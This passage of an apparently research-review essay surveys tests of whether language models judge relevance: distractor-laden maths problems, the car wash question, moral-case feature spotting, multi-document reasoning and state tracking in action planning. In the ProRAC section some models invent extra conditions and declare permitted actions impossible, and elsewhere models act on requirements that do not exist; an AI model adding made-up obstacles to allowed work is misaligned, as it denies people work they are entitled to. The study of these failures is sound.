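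An inherited ability is still real, though. The hired cook also learned from other people which remarks affect a menu. Text is also no longer the only source. DeepSeek trained V3.2 further by trial and error in more than 1,800 artificial environments, rewarding it for results, which is close to what *Common Sense Is All You Need* recommends. The inheritance view is a serious objection only if it predicts failures, for example with connections that people rarely write about.

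Oka's test can't settle this, because both sides would expect a high score. Writers giving directions have mentioned road closures far more often than mimosa. A better test would use two versions of the same problem. In one, the traveller has mentioned a pollen allergy, so the mimosa in the park matters. In the other, the plant is invented, and a separate note explains that its pollen interferes with hearing aids. The traveller wears a hearing aid and has to hear an announcement at the station. Both versions require the model to connect the traveller with the plant, but only the first connection is common in written text. The two versions would need to be equally long and equally hard for people. If models then did much worse on the invented plant, that would support the inheritance view. If they did equally well, they would be doing more than repeating writers' selections.

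Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy never sees a passage connecting osso buco with veal. They could then give both copies the notebook and a recipe that lists the ingredients, to test whether the copy that never saw the connection still finds page 40.

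## Whether language models can ignore irrelevant information

Researchers more commonly test whether a language model can judge relevance by taking problems it can already solve and adding distractors, which are details that don't change the answer. They then measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Since it could solve the original problems, the distractors should account for the drop.

In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The version with a distractor adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were slightly smaller than average. The total is still 190, because size doesn't affect the count. But OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, both subtracted the five and answered 185.

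### From shoe sizes to small kiwis

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 school problems that a model of the time could solve with at least one style of prompt, made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence, and tested a sample of 4,000 versions. When Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote out its steps, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of the modified ones. Its accuracy was 63% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 81% when it was off topic, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size.

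A distractor could lead Codex to a wrong answer even when Codex didn't use the number in it. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if each bar costs $8 and lasts two months. Codex correctly answered $48. After a sentence was added about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, Codex multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

With this style of prompt, Codex solved every version it was given for only 6% of the 100 problems. This is a strict standard, because each problem had about 40 versions. A model with a 95% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

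In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used clauses that seem relevant but aren't, such as the one about small kiwis. Both columns below show the percentage of correct answers to school problems with new names and numbers.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3 | 30.0 |
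| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Even o1-preview, the best of them, made some strange mistakes. One problem lists school supplies that cost $291 in total, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The model took off the 10% and charged him $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match problems to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning formally. (They also reported that changing only the numbers lowers accuracy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined that separate claim and found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models.)

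### Why would anyone mention the small kiwis?

Later models are much better at ignoring the sentences about shoe sizes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, keep high accuracy on Shi's problems. But when *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often changed their reasoning to fit those details.

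*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the problems with misleading clauses that Mirzadeh and colleagues never released. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each problem, and 945 were usable. The March 2026 test covered Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant, such as a remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. On the problems with these clauses, no model's accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

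GPT-4o hadn't changed since 2024, so a better model can't explain why its drop in accuracy disappeared. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* offers another explanation. It may be reasonable for a model to treat every detail in a problem as relevant, on the assumption that people mention only what matters. Mentioning Oliver's small kiwis would then suggest that they affect the count.

This assumption is usually right in conversation, as with Grandpa's remark about the butcher, and in school problems, which rarely contain pointless remarks. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of how the sentences in such problems relate to each other, left out Shi's test partly because adding a shoe size makes the text awkward or even incoherent. Some tests encourage models to make the assumption when it is wrong. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) fills up to 90% of the model's context with irrelevant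 documents, and its prompt introduces them as context "you may find useful".

A model can also try to solve a problem that makes no sense. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 standard problems on each of five attempts, but it also produced a solution to 29% of the nonsensical ones, when it should have objected.

The reply probably explains a large part of the drop, but I wouldn't let it explain everything.

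The inflation problem is about what Liam should pay *now*, so last year's prices are irrelevant whatever the questioner had in mind. The filter may also have removed some real failures. One distractor it rejected as ambiguous gave last month's sale price, much like the remark about inflation. A language model that classifies such a remark as ambiguous may have the same weakness as the models being tested. The second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the distractors, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero on its selection too.

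Researchers can test this reply more directly by telling the model that some information may be irrelevant. When Shi and colleagues did this, Codex's accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, still far below 95%. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama3-8B eight worked examples in which the right answer ignored the extra clause. A cooperative reader would have learned from these examples that the questioner includes irrelevant details, but the model's score didn't improve. So a reasonable assumption that the questioner includes only relevant information can't fully explain these older models' errors.

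A stricter test would ask two questions about each clause. After the remark about small kiwis, one question could ask how many kiwis Oliver picked on Sunday (88), which a model that uses every number would get wrong. The other could ask how many of Sunday's kiwis were not smaller than average (83), which would catch a model that ignores every odd remark.

Testing people on the same problems would show which distractors are ambiguous, but Shi and colleagues report no human scores. They cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems, but these studies can't show whether people are more distractible than language models.

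### Adding more distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, tested six models on word problems with 1 to 15 distractors, which are quantities that don't affect the solution. They generated the problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on each other, so they could add distractors without changing the solution. Each condition had 100 problems. On problems that take five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with 15. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

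The scores start low partly because one wrong step fails the whole solution and the problems use an unusual arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 4, so that 4 × 4 = 1. But both conditions apply however many distractors there are, so they don't explain why scores fall as distractors are added.

Models do better on simpler problems. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) hid a chain of four if-then rules among up to 128 unrelated ones and tested sixteen models that anyone can download, with 20 trials per condition. Most models stayed reliable with 32 unrelated rules, and at least six made no errors with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64 unrelated rules.

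However, the right answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model could have scored perfectly by answering "True" without reading the rules. The seven models that answer without reasoning first may have done this. In another part, one premise contradicted the chain, and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. These seven scored almost zero, usually because they answered "True" again. They may still have noticed the contradiction, since the prompt never explained that contradictions called for "Indeterminate", but their perfect scores with distractors are weak evidence that they can ignore irrelevant information. The result for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is stronger evidence. It scored perfectly with 128 distractors and also answered 72.5% of the contradictory problems correctly.

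The kind of distractor can matter more than the number. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surrounded a problem with others of the same type and tested five open models on 200 problems per condition. Moderate numbers of extra problems did little harm in arithmetic but more in analogy tasks, where each extra problem contained examples of a different rule that the model might apply by mistake. Shuffling the sentences of all the problems together hurt arithmetic most, reducing accuracy from 89.5% when each problem's sentences stayed together to 55.1%. The shuffling added no information, but the models had to work out which sentences belonged to the problem they were solving.

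Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of distractors in *Lost in the Noise*, using 2,766 tasks from eleven existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the original tasks, 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and 48.0 with text that a language model had written to resemble the question. The lookalike text lowered its score on competition mathematics only from 87.7 to 83.2, but lowered its score on questions that require combining several documents from 84 to 33. Such text can look like evidence for a wrong answer, so it might also mislead a careful human reader, which is much less likely with a random document.

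Lee and colleagues' most dramatic figure is a fall of about 80% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The fall is this large partly because they used the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores, and the model fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one test. The ordinary average of its eleven scores still fell by about 45%.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem in a small Qwen3 model. With lookalike distractors, a better prompt raised its average score only from 24.6 to 25.0. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information raised it to 33.4.

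### Longer texts

Irrelevant text might lower a model's accuracy even if none of it is misleading, because long texts can dilute attention. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as irrelevant text accumulated for Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On one set of tests, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for texts of around 20,000. The longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder, but accuracy also fell on tests that used the same kind of task at several lengths. All three models did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text.

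Results at much greater lengths are less clear. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested two newer models on questions about networks of linked items, in contexts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, while GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, though Gemini's 11-point drop could still be real. The kind of filler, such as essays or code, also made no obvious difference. GPT-5.6-Luna failed most of the questions at every length, so the amount of text was probably not its main difficulty.

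Removing irrelevant text is another way to test whether it does harm. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) did this with three Claude models on a test of finding a particular exchange in a long conversation. Cutting the conversation to a quarter of its length without regard to content lowered Opus's score by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exchange survived only 26% of these cuts, so a large drop was expected. When the cuts always spared the exchange, Opus's score fell by only 0.060 and Sonnet's by 0.112.

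Removing most of the rest of the conversation raised the score of only Haiku, the smallest of the three models. Its score rose by 0.198, which could be due to chance with 50 test items. The other two models' scores did not rise, which suggests that the rest of the conversation had not been distracting them.

### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think for longer, even though longer thinking is a natural remedy for distraction. In one task, each question begins by stating that you have an apple and an orange, continues with one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The task has two versions of 2,500 questions each. The distractors are statements about things like probabilities in one version and pieces of Python code in the other.

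Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% in the first version and about 80% in the second. In its written reasoning, it often reached the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use them. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less, and it improved on the questions with code when the model was asked to reason for longer.

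The most striking drop was in DeepSeek R1's accuracy, which fell from 70% to 30% between its shorter and longer attempts at questions with five distractors. Gema and colleagues had let the model reason freely five times on each question. But an attempt may be long because the model is already confused, so this comparison doesn't establish that the extra reasoning caused the errors. In a better experiment, where models were asked to reason for longer, R1 showed no such decline, while Opus 4 still did.

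A familiar opening could mislead a model more than distractors did. One question starts like the birthday paradox, describing a room full of people and the chance that two share a birthday, but then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the paradox and attempted a complicated solution, although the answer is 1. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning, adding distractors to questions like this tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognize.

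In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound important but predicted grades less well. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

More recently, Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about images generally mention irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers.

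But longer reasoning doesn't always do harm. Gema and colleagues found no such effect on Shi's problems, and gpt-oss-20b reasoned successfully despite 128 irrelevant rules. The difference may be whether the model can use the distractor in its reasoning, as it can use a probability in a calculation but can't use an unrelated rule. Written reasoning could help a model connect osso buco to Granny's remark about veal, but it also gives the model more chances to treat the colour of her cardigan as relevant.

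## Whether language models notice what matters when no one points it out

The problem about Oliver's kiwis contained everything a model needed to solve it, and the model only had to ignore an irrelevant detail. Granny's host had the harder task of remembering her remark about veal. A host who ignored the colour of her cardigan could still have cooked osso buco because the remark never came to mind.

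A decisive fact can be hard to notice because it is too obvious for anyone to state. For example, people who ask for directions to a car wash don't add that the car has to be there. A fact can also be stated but seem unimportant until it is combined with another. Granny's complaint about veal seems like small talk until someone plans a veal dish. Both kinds of fact are awkward to test for, because the question itself can draw the model's attention to them.

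### Ten facts about a city

Shoko Oka's test of the frame problem, in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, has this problem. In the prompt, Oka asks the model which of ten facts affect the route to the library and which it can ignore. The question reveals that the list contains both kinds and that the task is to sort them.

Thirteen models, counting a compressed copy of one of them, each answered five times. Each answer was scored out of 60, with ten points for each of six qualities. Only one quality was whether the model picked out the relevant information. The others included consistent reasoning, adapting to the closed path and explaining the route clearly. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models, Microsoft's Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and its predecessor Phi-1 scored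 zero every time.

GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own. Oka hid the names of the models, but GPT-4o may still have given higher marks to answers written in its own style. No people took the test or marked any answers, so nobody knows what a sensible city guide would have scored. The four leading models averaged between 7.4 and 9.2 out of ten for picking out relevant information alone. GPT-4o was inconsistent on one item, in which the windows of a distant building suddenly start flashing. This seems understandable, since the cause could be a reflection or a fire.

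These models' training text very probably includes discussions of Dennett's robots, so a model that warned R1 about the bomb might just be repeating the story. That would invalidate a test that reused a famous example, but it is less of a problem for Oka's test, which never names the frame problem in its prompt. Ordinary writing about dangerous buildings would help a model much more on that test than essays on the frame problem, which explain why relevance is hard to judge but not how a collapsing apartment building affects a walk to the library.

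### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a much shorter test spread on social media. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Opper, a company that connects customers to many language models, then put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that even models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 made mistakes. Only five of the 53 answered correctly every time.

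The models surely know that a car wash washes cars. Li and colleagues looked for what went wrong by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven open models, for which they could calculate the exact probability of each answer, and scored each model's preference as

score = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that let the need for the car settle the matter would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. In fact, all seven models' preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as their preference for walking to get coffee:

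score for car wash ≈ score for coffee − a roughly constant amount

So the models responded to the need for the car, but treated it as one consideration alongside the distance. Six of the seven recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, recommended driving at every distance, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, and the car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, which gives roughly −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favour of driving. If its preference for short walks had been stronger, the same drop would have left it recommending walking to the car wash.

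A correct answer to the original question is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed what mattered. Li and colleagues address this with 100 pairs of everyday decisions in which a tiny change removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp reverses the answer people prefer. The table shows how often five of the eleven groups tested chose the action needed to meet the requirement.

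| | When the requirement applies | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it acted on a nonexistent requirement in nearly a fifth of the other cases. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart as well as the people did, though the human scores are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their raters mostly agreed.

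Decisions that require an object to be present, like the original one, were still the hardest. The models chose correctly in 73% of these cases when the requirement applied, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. When the task was to get a car fitted with new tyres at a shop across the street, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

### Prompts that seem to help

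If the model already has the knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no further instructions, it was never right. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised its score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result, with no added facts about the car, raised it to 85%. Jo attributes this to the model having to state the goal before it reached a conclusion, which made the unstated requirement explicit.

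The improvement was unreliable in longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When given the same kind of instructions alone, the model recommended driving every time. When the instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a real product, it recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one version of the prompt and six of 20 with another. With the second version, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. Four others recommended driving without mentioning it.

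These two experiments used only the version in which driving is right, so their results could reflect either better judgment or a greater readiness to say "drive". Li and colleagues used their paired versions to test three similar prompts on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, and the gain was small. Another prompt, which told models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 much more likely to act on requirements that didn't exist.

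More recent results for the original question are patchy. In an undated poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and explained that the car had to be there, but this was only one answer. The question was also famous by then. A model trained on text from after February 2026 may have read the correct answer many times, which makes the objection about prior reading serious here. Paired questions partly address this objection, because a model that had only memorized "drive" would also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

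### Noticing a problem and going along anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 tasks that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each task includes numbers that can prompt a model to start calculating. To pass, the model must identify the problem and not offer a plan that depends on the impossible step.

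| Model | Identified the problem and declined | Noticed it but complied | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the tasks and selected versions that a strong model got wrong, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, and the comparison between models is more informative. The first four models in the table each failed to raise the problem in about a third of the tasks or slightly fewer, so they noticed it about equally often. Claude Opus 4.7 usually acted on what it noticed, whereas GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 usually mentioned the problem and then produced the plan anyway.

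Finding the right fact but not acting on it is a different failure from the one that spoiled Granny's dinner, where the host forgot the remark about veal. A host who remembered the remark and ignored it would have served the same osso buco, but only the forgetful host has a problem of relevance in the narrow sense. One could reply that treating a fact as mattering includes letting it change the plan. On that view, GLM-5.1 found the right fact but didn't realize its relevance.

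Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but that the way a task is framed suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked again without the misleading task. Each model then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But the models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so we would expect them to know about it. The result doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 never raised the problem in 60% of the tasks. It may well have known those facts too, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

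A general instruction to check first whether a task is possible also raised the scores substantially. But every task in the set is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

### Finding the moral features of a case

Moral philosophers face a version of the same problem. A typical test case describes someone who lies to a friend or steals a wallet, and the reader can tell from the words "lies" and "steals" what is at stake. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues argue in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) that whoever writes such a case has already done the hardest part of the moral thinking. A passer-by who sees an injured person has to recognize without such help that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't.

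Two experiments tested six language models. In each, models and people read short cases, listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and said what else they would want to know. About 590 other people, who had no expert training, then compared pairs of answers. The first experiment used twelve typical published cases. The second used twelve new cases, with morally loaded words removed and the relevant features scattered among irrelevant details.

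From the comparisons, Kilov and colleagues estimated a number β for each model, with ordinary people's answers fixed at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

e^β / (1 + e^β)

On the published cases, four of the six models did better than people at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with β = 0.33, which means that judges would prefer its answer over a person's about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, no model beat people at identifying the features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β fell the most, from 0.14 to −0.35, which means that judges would prefer its answer about 41% of the time, down from 53%. The rate was about 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek V3. Once the models had listed some features, they were about as good as people at giving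 reasons and reaching a conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", which describes the pattern fairly but makes the differences sound larger than they are. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones were not, so the models could have lost their advantage even if burying the features had no effect. Testing the models on the same cases with and without the highlighting would have settled whether burying the features mattered.

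The judges are another weak point. They rated professional philosophers no higher than other people, which might mean that philosophers have no special skill at this or that the judges couldn't recognize it. The human standard was also rather high, especially for a claim that models fall below it, because each human answer was the best of several, while each model's answer was its first.

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, later co-wrote a more favourable one, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). It uses dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier tests had marked models' free-form answers against these checklists. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the answers of three leading models covered 68% to 72% of the points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers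 had. The models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

This is good evidence that the models know what kinds of things matter morally, and that an omission from a short answer doesn't prove ignorance. It is weaker evidence of discernment. Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84%. If such a weak model's checklist can match a leading model's, writing checklists probably doesn't test what separates good judgment from poor. In a related comparison, points found only in the models' checklists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. Some of the models' extra points were surely worth having, but a long enough list will include most of what matters, just as R1D1 would eventually have deduced that the bomb was coming out with the wagon.

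Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well at their task and still fail where it "must discern what matters for itself". Neither study quite creates that situation, because both tell the models to look for moral considerations. For example, a model helping someone plan a surprise party would have to notice unprompted that the guest of honour is grieving.

### Rereading *Dracula*

Some facts become important only in combination. In *Dracula*, Mrs Westenra, who has a weak heart, dies of shock when a wolf crashes through a window. In a separate newspaper interview, a zookeeper describes a tall, thin man with red eyes who visited the wolves on the day one of them escaped, and the wolf returns with broken glass in its head. A reader counting Dracula's victims needs both documents to connect him to her death.

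In *Realize What Matters*, the program R3CON made both this connection and the one about the captain's corpse, and it found all 13 victims when nine rival systems failed. The novel may have been in the training data of the language model R3CON uses, but the model hadn't simply recalled the answer. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered 31 without the text, and it was wrong again with the entire novel in its context.

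The two larger tests are more informative than a single novel chosen as an illustration. CorpusQA's questions require combining information from hundreds of documents, and Loong's are about academic papers, financial reports and legal cases. R3CON led its best rivals by 19.88 and 8.42 percentage points, and the researchers removed parts of the program to find out where those leads came from.

| | CorpusQA | Loong |
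|---|---|---|
| R3CON | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| Without first summarizing what is relevant | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Without organizing the information into tables or similar structures | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Best of the nine rivals | 50.8% | 29.0% |

Most of the program's advantage comes from summarizing what is relevant to the question. On Loong, its lead was also larger on questions that require joining facts in a chain of reasoning (about 9 points) than on those that require finding a fact in one document (about 2 points). It still got nearly two thirds of the Loong questions wrong.

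The researchers designed R3CON around Vervaeke and colleagues' idea that relevance depends on the task and emerges as a reader goes back and forth between the parts and the whole. If that back-and-forth caused the gains, the second round of summaries, in which the model rereads each document in light of the others, should improve accuracy considerably. But one round gave about the same accuracy as two.

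Rereading may still be useful. When R3CON later organizes the information, it goes through every document again with all the summaries in view, so some connections may emerge then. The researchers removed the summaries altogether, which took away both the selection of relevant material and the chance to reread the documents in light of it. Hiding only the other documents' summaries during the later stage would separate the two effects.

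The competing systems' results don't follow the theory closely either. The researchers classify RAPTOR, which builds summaries of summaries, as a system in which earlier reading informs later interpretation, and StructRAG as one that handles each document independently. On CorpusQA, StructRAG scored 50.8% and RAPTOR 12.1%, though the gap may have other causes because the systems also differ in other ways, including whether they know the question when they summarize. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had no built-in procedure of this kind and scored 70% on CorpusQA with Claude Sonnet 5. R3CON scored 71% with a much smaller model, at less than a third of the cost.

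These results support the program's design but give little support to the theory of relevance realization, because the program doesn't use the theory's distinctive parts, which are the three trade-offs and the opposed processes that balance them. Someone who had never heard of the theory could have decided to summarize documents with the question in mind and then reread them. The theory may have suggested a good design without correctly explaining how people find what matters.

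### Proofs and distant fields

R3CON's documents belonged together, but Fodor's claim about isotropy was that a relevant fact can come from anywhere, and he doubted that computation could find such facts. Mathematics is a severe test because a problem in one field can sometimes be solved with a method from another field that nobody had connected with it. In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Such a proof counts against Fodor to the extent that the system brought in a method from another field that nobody had suggested in the prompt or in earlier work on the problem.

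Even a perfect example would leave part of his problem unsolved. When a system tries to prove a theorem, someone has already stated what it has to prove, and a proof either works or doesn't. The system can therefore try many far-fetched ideas, much as Dietrich and Fields's "promiscuous" search would, and keep the one that succeeds. It doesn't need to recognize in advance that an idea from a distant field is relevant, because it can find out by trying to complete the proof.

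Fodor was mainly concerned with how people decide what to believe, where no such check exists. Granny's host can't cook a thousand dinners and keep the one Granny likes. The host also has no list of everything that would make the dinner a success. They might get the food right but forget that Granny can no longer manage the stairs to the dining room.

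## AI systems that act: side effects, unchanged facts and unfamiliar settings

Dennett judged his robots by whether they saved the battery. A language model faces a similar test when it steers a robot or runs commands on a computer. It has to keep track of what its actions have changed and what they have left unchanged, and a side effect it overlooks can do damage.

### Keeping track of what changes

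In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested how well language models keep this kind of record. In one problem, truck 2 starts at depot 1, and crate 0 is on a pallet somewhere else with nothing on top of it. Somebody drives truck 2 to depot 0. The model must then judge several statements, including that crate 0 is "not clear", meaning that something is on top of it. This statement is false because driving the truck doesn't affect the crate. Other problems have sequences of up to 19 actions, and one mistake along the way can make the answer wrong.

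The ProRAC method works through such problems in stages. The model first picks out the starting state, the list of actions and the question. It then receives the actions one at a time, each with the current state and a plain-English description of what every kind of action requires and changes. It checks that the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. After the last action, it compares the question with the final state. People write the descriptions, so the model doesn't have to infer the effects of an action such as driving a truck.

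Wu and Liu tested ProRAC with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on three sets of problems. TRAC is about stacking blocks and has at most five actions per problem. All three models scored 100% on it with ProRAC, but all except one of their scores were already above 88% when they answered directly. On ACPBench, most scores were also high without the method, and the gains were uneven. Every score there is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten questions per task. The longer problems in ActionReasoningBench produced the largest differences. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers with and without ProRAC.

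| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of actions, "Mystery" problems | 45.5 → 91.3 | 52.2 → 65.2 | 52.2 → 100 |
| Full state, trucks and crates | 73.7 → 94.7 | 81.6 → 65.8 | 76.3 → 81.6 |
| Full state, moving around a grid | 80.0 → 53.3 | 66.7 → 60.0 | 73.3 → 69.2 |

The method helped the two larger models on most tasks but often made GPT-4o-mini worse. It also lowered all three scores in the last row. Wu and Liu suggest this is because the starting state of the grid problems lists every connection between places, which gives the model a lot of text to handle at each step.

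Copying may be part of the problem. ProRAC makes the model rewrite the unchanged facts after every action, and each rewrite could introduce a mistake. If the chance of a copying mistake were 1% per action, a model would get through 19 actions without a copying mistake only about 83% of the time. The old sleeping dog strategy avoids this because it never rewrites the unchanged facts. A language model could list only the changes and leave ordinary software to store the unchanged facts.

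Wu and Liu also looked at what went wrong in the incorrect answers, and matched the errors to the three classic problems about action:

- **Frame problem.** A model sometimes changed the state of an object that had nothing to do with the action, as if driving truck 2 had moved a crate at another depot.
- **Ramification problem.** After moving a block from the top of another block to the table, a model recorded that the moved block was clear but not that the one underneath had become clear too.
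- **Qualification problem.** Models, especially GPT-4o-mini, invented extra conditions for an action and declared it impossible when the description allowed it.

These errors only loosely match the logical frame problem, which was about how to state what an action leaves unchanged. A model that moves the wrong crate has made a mistake in applying a principle it usually applies correctly. The errors resemble the qualification problem even less, because inventing obstacles to an action was a mistake here only because somebody had already listed them all. Without such a list, it would be sensible for a robot to consider whether the wagon's wheel had jammed.

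All three models date from 2024, and newer ones can keep much better records. The models also didn't have to do the harder job of working out which things could change and which actions could change them, because the problem descriptions specified both.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of turn-based games in which the player is "never told the objective nor provided instructions". The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal probably is, and then plan how to reach it.

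ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and it scores a model by comparing the model's number of actions with that baseline. People can solve all the games, but most individuals don't get a perfect score. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

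When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, one scored 100%.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

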